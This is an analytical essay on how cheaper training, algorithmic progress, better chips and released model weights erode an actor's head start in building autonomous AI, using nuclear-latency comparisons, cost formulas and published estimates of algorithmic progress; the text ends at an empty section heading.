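# How Cheaper Training and Released Model Weights Erode a Head Start in Autonomous AI

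## What a head start in autonomous AI is, and why it can shrink

An autonomous AI system pursues goals over many steps without a human approving each one. A government or company may fear rivals having such a system but not want to field one itself, because it doubts that anyone could control it or because its rivals would follow. It can instead keep the chips, staff and trained models it would need to build one quickly, and leave the last steps undone. How much this protects it depends on how quickly it and its rivals could each finish, and on how those times change while it waits.

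Writers on AI have no settled name for this strategy. The closest terms come from the study of nuclear weapons, where "hedging" means keeping the option to build a bomb without building one. By extension, a *hedger* is an actor that keeps the ability to field autonomous AI quickly but does not field it. Its *latency* is the time it would need to get a working autonomous AI after deciding to field one. Its *head start*, or latency advantage, is its fastest rival's latency minus its own.

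A latency needs a fixed end point. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most tasks, is a poor one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead recommends tracking specific dangerous capabilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and AI research that runs without people. These capabilities will not arrive together, so a rival may be years from one and weeks from another. Autonomy may also come late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system could count as AGI in economic terms while lacking autonomous goal-pursuit. A hedger therefore has a separate head start for each capability it worries about, and the shortest may matter most.

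### Absolute latency and the head start

As an invented example, suppose a hedger could field autonomous AI in 3 months and its fastest rival could do so in 24, giving the hedger a head start of 21 months. If better methods make the work four times faster for everyone, the hedger needs 0.75 months and the rival needs 6, so the head start shrinks to 5.25 months. The hedger is still eight times as fast as its rival, but it has lost three quarters of its head start.

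Some steps, such as authorising the system, testing it and putting it into service, do not get quicker with better methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints can keep a finished system out of wide use for some time. If such steps keep the hedger from going below 1 month, the head start in the example is 5 months rather than 5.25. This difference is small, but it matters more as the work gets quicker. After a twelvefold speed-up, the rival needs 2 months and the hedger still needs 1. After a twenty-fourfold speed-up they draw level, and beyond that point a rival that skips the reviews finishes first. A cautious hedger is exposed to this because its minimum time depends partly on its caution.

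Absolute latency also matters, because a hedger's latency must be shorter than the warning it gets of a rival's project. If it learns of the project two months before completion but needs three months to respond, it will be too late, however large its head start was when the rival began. The warning may be short. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) described a possible "runway" to AGI, a stage at which researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and can state the remaining problems clearly, so a massively funded project could finish much sooner than its rivals expect. The paper compared this stage to nuclear physics just before the Manhattan Project. If so, a rival's latency could suddenly drop by years when the runway becomes visible, and outsiders may not notice.

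A head start also differs from a lead between actors who are both building. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower in AI development, measures such a lead in two ways. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. The catch-up time is the number of months the leader could halt and remain ahead. A hedger has chosen not to complete its system, so its head start is the difference between the time it still needs and the time a rival still needs. If nothing else changed and the rival started today, the hedger in the first example could wait 21 months before starting its own work. The lifetime of a head start is how long the hedger can wait and still field its system before a rival does. In this example, the lifetime is less than 21 months if the rival's path gets shorter during the wait.

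### What there is to build

How developers make these systems determines which parts of the path can shorten. Most current AI consists of neural networks, which the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes in *Keep the Future Human* as sets of billions or trillions of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. *Training* means adjusting them repeatedly so that the network scores better on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Running* the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to produce an answer or an action.

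Training and running a model both take computation, or *compute*. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. A developer pays for a training run once but pays to run the model every time someone uses it. An autonomous system that works through thousands of steps, perhaps in many copies at once, can use a lot of compute. Two actors with the same weights but different amounts of compute may therefore differ widely in what they can do with them.

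Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download and, with the necessary hardware, run. Anyone who has the weights can also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples to add a skill or change its behaviour, which usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. A developer turns a model into an agent by adding software that gives the model tools, stores its intermediate results and feeds them back for the next step.

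An actor's latency is therefore the total time it needs to acquire chips and data, train a base model, fine-tune it for long tasks, write the surrounding software, and test and authorise the result. A hedger has done most of this work in advance. A rival that starts from nothing has to do all of it, but one that downloads a capable model can skip training the base model, which is the most expensive step.

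### Nuclear latency

Nuclear latency is a country's capacity to build nuclear weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's nuclear programme, treats it as a spectrum that runs from a uranium mine and a research reactor up to large enrichment plants, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. Latency does not imply intent. Many countries could build a bomb but show no sign of planning to, while hedgers develop the option on purpose. Christopher Ford, a former US official for nonproliferation, argues in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) that some latency is the default condition of the nuclear age, because nobody can erase the know-how and almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it wanted to.

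Political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives the fullest account of what a country gains from latency. It describes three ways a state without a bomb might deter an attack. The state can threaten to acquire a bomb, which would itself harm an adversary that wants no new nuclear powers ("deterrence by proliferation"). It can threaten to assemble a bomb and use it in retaliation ("delayed attack"). Or it can leave others unsure whether it already has one ("doubt").

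All of these share the problem of delay. An attacker may not think that far ahead, or may give little weight to a punishment that is years away. It may also expect to win before the punishment comes. A defender that needs five years to build a bomb cannot deter a conquest that takes four. Building a bomb would also be expensive for the defender and bring sanctions, so adversaries may not believe the threat. The latent programme can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants.

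Fuhrmann thinks states can manage these problems under certain conditions. The state needs a known ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, which shortens the delay, and the stakes must be high enough to make its threat believable. It also helps if others do not see the state as already set on arming, and deterrence by proliferation requires this. Fuhrmann (2026) kept these conditions in an August reassessment, *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, and again judged Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well placed to meet them. All three can make fissile material, and few observers suspect them of running a bomb programme.

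Iran is the hard case for Fuhrmann's theory. It could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks, and in 2024 its officials openly threatened to build one. Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* finds that Iran on balance met Fuhrmann's conditions and should have succeeded in deterring an attack, but that its programme had become advanced enough to alarm its enemies while still vulnerable enough to tempt them to strike. How far this counts against the theory depends on whether Iran met the condition of restraint. Two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, warned that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was set on building a bomb, and that this belief was feeding calls for preventive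 action. Either way, being closer to a weapon did not make Iran safer. A hedger in AI could face the same problem, since its rivals can see its data centres and have only its word that it will stop short.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear head start lasts because fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) is hard to get. Producing it is by far the most difficult step in building a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* counts eighteen countries that have tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges and seven that have succeeded. Those seven took ten years on average to reach a demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one; Iran took twenty-one. A state with a working programme can thus be two decades ahead of one that starts from scratch. Fissile material is also physical, so states can lock it up, inspectors can count it, and two countries can't hold the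 same kilogram at once.

Model weights are a file, so a developer that publishes them or has them stolen keeps its own copy while others gain theirs. A training method can also be copied once someone has described it. This is the main difference from fissile material, which guards and inspectors can keep scarce. A single release of weights can give many actors the product of a training run that only a few could have paid for. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material in AI, and Aguirre's case for enforceable limits on AI computation rests partly on the fact that only a handful of companies make them. But limited access to chips restricts how much an actor can train and run, without removing a model the actor already has.

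Nuclear head starts shrink too, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. Ford observes that enrichment and reprocessing are becoming more accessible and easier to conceal, and Fuhrmann allows that a highly industrialised state without an enrichment programme might now build a weapon in less than a year if it made this its top priority. But a state can't download a finished enrichment plant the way a developer can download a trained model once its weights are released.

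Waiting also carries a different risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations in a game-theoretic model. In a nuclear standoff the threat of retaliation makes waiting safe. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I a cost the attacker pays in either case. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

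V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

At even odds the threshold is 2I + D, so the worse the war would be, the larger the prize must be before anyone starts it. In the paper's race to AGI, D drops out of the threshold because a player that holds back does nothing to lower the chance of catastrophe. Its rival may cause one anyway, and no second strike protects the side that waited. This result depends on the assumption that whoever first gets an obedient AGI completely dominates everyone else. If the first system gave only a partial advantage, a hedger could still respond afterward, as a latent nuclear state hopes to. If the assumption is even roughly right, a hedger has to act before its rival does, and its only protection is its head start.

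### How a head start wears away

Several processes help rivals catch up while the hedger waits. Training gets cheaper as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with less computation; *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that such methods undermine forecasts based on hardware limits. Developers also release model weights, which others then fine-tune. Rivals copy the leaders too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of leading American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have proven, and read published research, and that spies can steal secrets or the weights themselves. Finally, stocks of chips grow and the chips improve. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, notes that a pause in training does not stop progress in hardware.

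These processes affect the two latencies differently. Cheaper training shortens both, as in the fourfold example, so the head start shrinks roughly in proportion. A release can be worse for the hedger, which already has a comparable model and gains little from another. If a downloaded model saves the rival 15 of its 24 months and saves the hedger nothing, the head start falls from 21 months to 6 in a day. Secrecy and security can slow some copying, but they don't help against weights that a third party publishes.

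At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has said that it lost part of a lead by waiting. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post scornful of the company, quotes its head, Dario Amodei, on the decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is the company's own estimate, made in its defence. The case is also only loosely comparable to a hedger's, because Anthropic had already built the model it was holding back. A hedger with work still to do would have to fit that work into whatever lead remained.

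## How fast the cost of training to a fixed capability falls

A rival that can't afford to train a capable model today may be able to afford an equally capable one in a year or two. How long it has to wait depends on the combined rate at which training methods and chips improve.

Better methods can greatly reduce the computing needed to train a model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), for example, compares two models from 2024: DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million GPU-hours for training (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for a model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the company published what it had changed, including activating only a few parts of the network for each word and doing much of the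 arithmetic at lower precision.

Better training data also saves computation, and it may account for most of the gain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a calculation. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold saving every year would multiply to a factor of about a million between them. The two networks look too similar for new algorithms to explain a saving that large. Developers now train on heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. All of these savings, including those from data, are usually called *algorithmic progress*.

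Chips are improving more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average dollar spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025 bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Performance per dollar rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use purchase prices and the peak speeds on specification sheets, so an actor that rents its chips or has to use old ones may see a different rate.

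### When a smaller budget becomes enough

Suppose a training run costs C today and an actor has only C/R to spend, so that its budget is R times too small. Let g be the factor by which algorithmic progress cuts the required operations each year, and h the factor by which performance per dollar grows. After t years the run costs C/(gh)^t. The actor can afford it once (gh)^t reaches R, which gives

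t = ln R / (ln g + ln h).

The table gives the wait in months for several values of g, first with chip prices frozen (h = 1) and then with the recent rate of h = 1.49.

| g (yearly algorithmic factor) | R = 10, h = 1 | R = 10, h = 1.49 | R = 100, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 18 | 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 13 | 31 |
| 16 | 10 | 9 | 20 |
| 60 | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The wait grows with the logarithm of R, so an actor whose budget is a hundredth of the training cost waits only twice as long as one whose budget is a tenth of it. Cheaper chips shorten the wait by seven months when g is 3 and by less than a month when g is 60.

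Company accounts give a sense of how large R can be. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese developer, spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. That makes R about 35. Algorithmic progress alone would close this gap in 39 months at 3x a year, 24 months at 6x and 10 months at 60x. These times assume that MiniMax's budget stays the same, and would be shorter if it grew.

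It is less clear how much a follower has to spend. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs behind released models took 10% of spending on model development at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that learns from the leaders which experiments to skip might pay for little more than the final run. If it has to repeat them all, it could spend four to ten times as much. With costs falling 3x a year, a tenfold higher cost would add about 25 months to the follower's wait. MiniMax's larger share fits the idea that followers skip experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

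The formula also gives only the date on which an actor could pay for the run. The rest of its latency comes on top.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The value of g makes the largest difference to the answer, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten. The oldest of the widely used estimates comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They started from an established formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word:

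L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Ho's team replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a 2023 model with a billion parameters counts as larger than a 2018 model of the same size. They fitted the growth rates to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly three each year.

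That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the data stop before developers began training models to reason at length. Although often cited, the figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64x, recalculated on newer data.

Most of the same institute's later work uses test scores instead of loss. A single test is of little use over several years, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. Each model gets a capability C and each test a difficulty, and the model's expected score depends on the gap between them. They then assumed that

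C = k ln F + b,

where F is the training compute, k shows how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data.

Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared a recipe, and only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. Their average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

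The estimated rate depends heavily on k, the capability gained from extra compute, which was estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone would give a rate of 4x a year. Llama 3.1 alone would give 20x, because extra compute adds less capability in that family, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to drop it.

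The highest of the three estimates also appeared in December 2025, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of thresholds on an index that averages ten tests. For each threshold, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then drew a line through them. The required compute fell by 16x a year on the median line. On a mean that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most, it fell by 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x. Those rates halve the required compute every 2.9 and 2 months, respectively.

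Trend lines fitted to so few points can give extreme rates. At one threshold, Scher got a fall of almost 30,000x a year. Epoch AI's overview explains how this happens using GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, did about as well, and used perhaps a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month compounds to 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million, over a year. Nobody thinks methods improved that much. xAI had used far more compute than others needed to match its model.

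A commenter on Scher's post made a similar objection, that the results were driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute. With both removed, the weighted mean fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable. Despite this disagreement, the two made similar forecasts of the compute needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model one year later. Scher expected a twentieth of the original compute, and the commenter expected about a thirteenth. Scher's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200x.

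### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study holds fixed. The 2024 paper holds loss constant, which measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at mathematics or programming with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. The later studies hold test scores constant, and developers train models to do well on tests. Some of the test questions may also have been in the later models' training data. Scher's index includes recent tests of software tool use, which hardly any developers were training for in 2023, so older models look worse on it than they did on the tasks of their time. These differences push the newer estimates up, and Scher's the most.

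The studies also cover different parts of the training process. Training a finished base model further improves its scores, and the two later studies include some of that gain but mostly leave the extra training out of their compute figures. A reasoning model can also do better by writing thousands of words before it answers. This shifts part of the compute from training to running the model, and none of the three studies counts the compute used to run it.

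Scher also measures something different from Ho and colleagues. He tracks *catch-up* progress, the falling cost of matching an existing model. Followers know that the result is possible and can copy the leader's work. Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how fast methods improve at the frontier, so they excluded models they knew had learned from a larger one. When they tried a version of Scher's method in an appendix, they got a median of about 10x a year, with results from 2 to 400x, and judged it unreliable. Scher replies, rightly for his purpose, that a study of catch-up has no reason to exclude such models, since followers will copy whenever they can.

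Other evidence favours the lower and middle figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates from this that training efficiency improved 2 to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published figures of 3 to 4x a year, though one is a guess by Anthropic's Amodei and another is based on the price of running models. Epoch AI's overview gives a best guess of 10x a year when later training stages are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50x.

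These sources don't cover which rate a hedger should use, but the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress suggests that it depends on whether anyone has already built a system with the dangerous capability. If some developer has, rivals are catching up, and 16x or more is the prudent assumption. If everyone has stopped short of it, there is no finished system to imitate, and something closer to 6x seems reasonable. At 6x, algorithmic progress alone closes a tenfold budget gap in 15 months, compared with 10 months at 16x. The hedger can't count on the slower rate for long, because it no longer applies once any third party builds the system. Both rates are averages, and the gains may vary with the scale of training and between developers.

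### What restricting chips would change

A hedger with influence over the chip supply might try to slow this decay by denying chips to its rivals. In the formula, such limits raise R and can lower h. Whether they also lower g depends on how much compute researchers need to invent better methods.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He then worked out from the original papers how much computation each had taken to develop. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was developed in experiments on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full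 training run, though some still had to be tried on many chips at once.

About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations would have been possible even if no project could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible if each project were limited to eight H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. Eight H100s cost about $208,000 at the 2025 price Epoch AI uses. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

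His figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of testing an idea at full size, so the actual amount of computation was higher. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computation, the amount grew by about 2.5x a year. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might start to limit research. But researchers short of chips would probably learn to use them more carefully.

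Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, instead weighs innovations by how much compute they save, and his conclusion is less encouraging for developers with few chips. In experiments on a small model, he and his colleagues in the Sanderson study got a combined saving of about 3.5x from three techniques that work at any size. The Transformer alone saves 10 to 50x, but only in large models. Josephson guesses that innovations that depend on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. He expects export controls to slow progress, but not stop it, by making such innovations harder to find and confirm.

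The two studies are largely compatible. Google's researchers invented the Transformer on eight chips, but somebody had to train large models to learn how useful it was, and everyone else could then read about the results. Chip limits on rivals should therefore lower g mainly when nobody outside the limits is doing large-scale testing, or when those who do it keep their results secret.

Chip limits can more reliably add a delay. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, delivers about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. A developer confined to it faces an R about three times larger, which adds 12 months to its wait at 3x a year, 7 months at 6x and 3 months at 60x. At 6x, freezing chip performance would lengthen the wait for a tenfold gap from 13 months to 15. A hedger gains some time from such measures, but the faster methods improve, the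 less time it gains, and the head start keeps shrinking afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

Autonomous AI has to carry out long tasks, and pre-training alone teaches this poorly, so developers add *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. None of the three estimates of g measures the cost of RL. Scher believes that for most models in his data, the stages after pre-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. Epoch AI finds too little public data on these stages to fit a trend.

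Sources from 2026 suggest that RL accounts for a growing share of training costs. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in the industry newsletter article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that the leading laboratories are now focusing on scaling up RL. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing company's blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that the software firm Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model.

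Small academic projects publish fuller accounts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes adapting existing models to Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for the main RL stage and 327 for all the team's other training. Failed attempts brought the RL total to 2,472 GPU-hours. These figures exclude pre-training the base models, which others had paid for, but a rival that started from downloaded weights wouldn't have to pay for that either.

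Training also takes more computation when tasks are longer. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) gives the computation for generating attempts of length N as proportional to N(C + N), where C is the length of the prompt. For long attempts this grows with the square of N, so an attempt ten times as long takes up to a hundred times as much computation. To avoid this growth, the paper proposes that the model work in short stretches and pass a summary from each to the next.

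Training an agent in a narrow skill can still be cheap. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes training an agent to operate a set of simulated everyday apps. In the main run, the agent made 259,200 attempts, averaging about 42 turns each, in 42 hours on 64 GPUs. That is about 2,690 GPU-hours, or $4,000 to $8,000 at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for rented GPUs. However, the training used only 90 tasks, and a general agent would need far more variety.

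Researchers disagree about how this cost will develop. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models. He found that a gain that takes 100 times more computation when running a model takes about 10,000 times more through RL training. He argues that developers could afford such increases only because they had started with almost no RL training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the budget, and that methods have probably improved considerably since. It also estimates that the price of *running* a model of fixed capability falls very roughly 5 to 10x a year. That should make RL cheaper too, because a large part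 of the work is generating attempts. In the second RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, for example, generation took more than 80% of the time.

A hypothetical case shows how much the rate at which RL gets cheaper could matter to a hedger. Suppose pre-training and RL each make up half the cost of an autonomous system, pre-training gets 6x cheaper each year, and a rival has a tenth of the budget it needs. If RL gets cheaper at the same rate, the rival can afford the system in 15 months. If RL gets only 3x cheaper each year, the rival has to wait 20 months. If RL doesn't get cheaper at all, the rival can never afford the system without a larger budget, because RL alone would cost five times what it has.

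## Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Cheaper training brings a capability within a rival's budget, but it also lets the richest developer build something better for the same money. A leader can therefore stay ahead while prices fall. Whether staying ahead protects a hedger depends on what the hedger needs the lead for.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the standard account. An actor invests i dollars in compute. Its hardware turns the money into b operations, so b = f_h(i), and its algorithms turn the operations into performance, so p = f_a(b). Together these give

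p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_c stands for what they call compute efficiency. As chips and methods improve, f_c rises for every value of i.

Cheaper training has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can afford it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys more performance over time, which helps the largest investors too.

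Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor can build one first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. In a later summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery and its reproduction by many others the "critical period", which they expect will usually be short.

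The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leaders also keep more of their methods secret. Both trends widen their lead, but followers can sometimes get hold of a leader's model, which narrows it.

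Epoch AI points out that distillation mostly widens access, while the new methods in DeepSeek-V3 should improve even the largest models. Methods like DeepSeek-V3's make bigger training runs more worthwhile, so leading developers may respond by spending more.

### A constant lead and a fixed threshold

An invented example shows why a lead in capability may not help a hedger. Suppose an actor's capability score rises by one point each time its effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows tenfold, and autonomous AI becomes possible at a score of 10. A leader scores 10, and a rival with a hundredth of its budget scores 8. A hedger with the leader's budget has stopped at 9.5 to stay below the threshold. If methods improve 6x a year and chips 1.49x, an actor that keeps training on a constant budget gains about 0.95 points a year.

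| Month | Leader | Rival | Hedger | Leader minus rival | Hedger minus rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 36 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 2.0 | −1.4 |

The leader stays two points ahead throughout, but the rival still crosses the threshold after 25 months. The rival passes the hedger's finished model six months before that. The performance effect has raised what the hedger could build, so if the hedger has kept its chips and staff, it can still overtake the rival, but only by training again. The date by which the hedger must finish depends only on the access effect.

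Pilz and colleagues also describe how smaller actors can catch up when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which leaders had little left to gain. A hedger that refuses to cross a danger threshold in effect sets a ceiling for itself that doesn't bind its rivals. Pilz and colleagues point out that if a developer recognises a model as uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it, falling costs would still spread the ability to build such models.

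Nor does a growing lead protect the threshold. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer on a fixed budget with a leader that triples its spending every year. Both start with the same compute, methods improve 2.8x a year and chips 1.36x. The fixed-budget developer then follows the leader's path at a fraction of its pace,

ρ = ln(2.8 × 1.36) / ln(2.8 × 1.36 × 3) ≈ 0.55.

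The follower needs 3.6 years to reach a capability that the leader reaches in two, and 7.3 years to reach one that the leader reaches in four. The delay keeps growing, but the follower eventually reaches every capability the leader does. If methods improved 6x a year instead, ρ would be about 0.66, and the follower would need 6.1 years to reach what the leader reached in four.

### Whether cheap models converge on the best

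Some researchers go further and argue that cheap models will eventually be about as good as the best ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, base this on diminishing returns to compute. They compare a leader whose spending grows 3.57x a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both start with $1,000, and both benefit from methods that improve 2.8x a year and chips that improve 1.4x. The loss of each model is

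L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the floor for the loss.

With these numbers, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much as the meek developer but gains little from it, because both models are close to the lowest loss they can reach. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about year ten.

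No leader could keep increasing its spending at this rate for twenty years, because its budget would grow from $1,000 to more than $100 trillion. If its spending levelled off, the gap in loss would still close, because better methods and chips would keep moving both models towards the same minimum loss.

Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed, low range of running costs were catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This is weak evidence about what a developer can train on a small budget. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap with the best models seemed to stay constant or grow, and they called the data inconclusive.

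The assumed figure for chips is close to Epoch AI's recent measurement, and most newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than 2.8x, which would make convergence faster. The assumption that both developers are learning to predict the same body of human text looks weaker, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that human text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure that their result would hold for either method. They also made an exception for contests, where a small advantage can decide the winner.

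The most serious doubt is whether loss measures what matters. All three joined Fogelson and Brown on the 2026 paper, which qualifies the original argument. It proves that scores with an upper limit always converge if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Nobody can score above 100% on a test, for example, so the follower eventually gets as close to the limit as the leader. For scores without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. A score that grows with log C, like the one in the table above, grows too fast for the gap to close.

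The same skill can give either result. Suppose an agent has to get n steps right in a row and fails each with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it can complete with probability q has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

steps. An agent that fails 0.1% of steps completes tasks of about 690 steps half the time. One that fails 0.01% manages about 6,900. On a test of single steps they would score 99.9% and 99.99%, which looks like a tie, although one of them can work ten times as long without help.

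For autonomous AI, the length of task a model can complete is closer to what people care about, so a leader could keep a large advantage over cheap models. But a rival doesn't have to match the leader to be dangerous. If an attack takes 700 steps, an agent that can reliably complete them is enough, and a more capable agent can't raise the success rate above 100%. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about capabilities that do most of their harm once a model passes a fixed level, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards building a biological weapon. Other dangers have no such level. For example, the number of targets an attacker can hit at once may keep growing with its resources.

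The formula for n is idealised and probably understates how quickly agents improve. Under the loss formula above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found that the length of task agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months over the long run. At the growth rates Fogelson and colleagues use, effective compute grows only about fourfold in seven months. Later training stages and better tools may account for much of the difference. If so, followers could reach a fixed task length sooner than the loss formula implies.

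### Whose methods improve

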